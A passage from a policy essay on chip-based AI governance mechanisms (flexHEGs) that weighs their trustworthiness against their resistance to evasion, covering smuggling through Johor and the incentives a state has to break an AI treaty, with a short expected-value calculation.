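The better design scores lower on evasion because the missing chips still work in China. Officials can punish the company in Johor and stop its next order, but these penalties have little effect on a shell company that was going to disappear anyway.

### Too weak to enforce, or too strong to trust

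The low score for evasion points to a serious problem with all these designs. Buyers can trust a mechanism that can't stop their chips, but a state determined to cheat can accept the mechanism, ignore it when it matters and keep computing. If designers add the power to stop chips, they bring back the keys, servers and foreign control that make a mechanism hard to trust.

Sharing control among states may not solve this if one of them makes the chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. If Washington, Beijing and Brussels all had to approve each rule, the United States would still be much better placed to hide a weakness in the design or order unrestricted chips for itself. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without the hardware. Malaysia could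 not do this, so the rules would bind it much more tightly than they would bind the United States.

Proponents reply that inspectors could monitor the chip factories and national intelligence agencies would look for secret ones, so a state that broke the agreement would have little time to benefit before others responded. In Petrie and colleagues' model, an agreement could last if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, uncoordinated development seems to carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the state values winning less than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

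A simplified calculation shows why these numbers matter. If the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01.

That is almost exactly the same as keeping it. If quick detection cuts the chance of winning to 50%, the value of breaking the agreement falls to about 0.68. But a government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny, or that losing the race would be unbearable, might reach a different conclusion.

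This reply is reasonable for a treaty between states that already fear AI. It doesn't help much before they do, and states that trusted each other enough to develop the hardware together might be content with ordinary inspections. Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods could make flexHEGs unnecessary in that case.

Proponents have a better reply on smuggling, which is that a check doesn't have to stop every chip. Mulligan argues that even an insecure location check could give BIS an early warning and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. Feldgoise likewise says the goal of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. By that standard, the better design for Johor could be worthwhile even with a score of 1 for evasion, provided BIS has enough investigators to follow up on the reports. A treaty that depended on catching one secret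 training run would need a much higher score.
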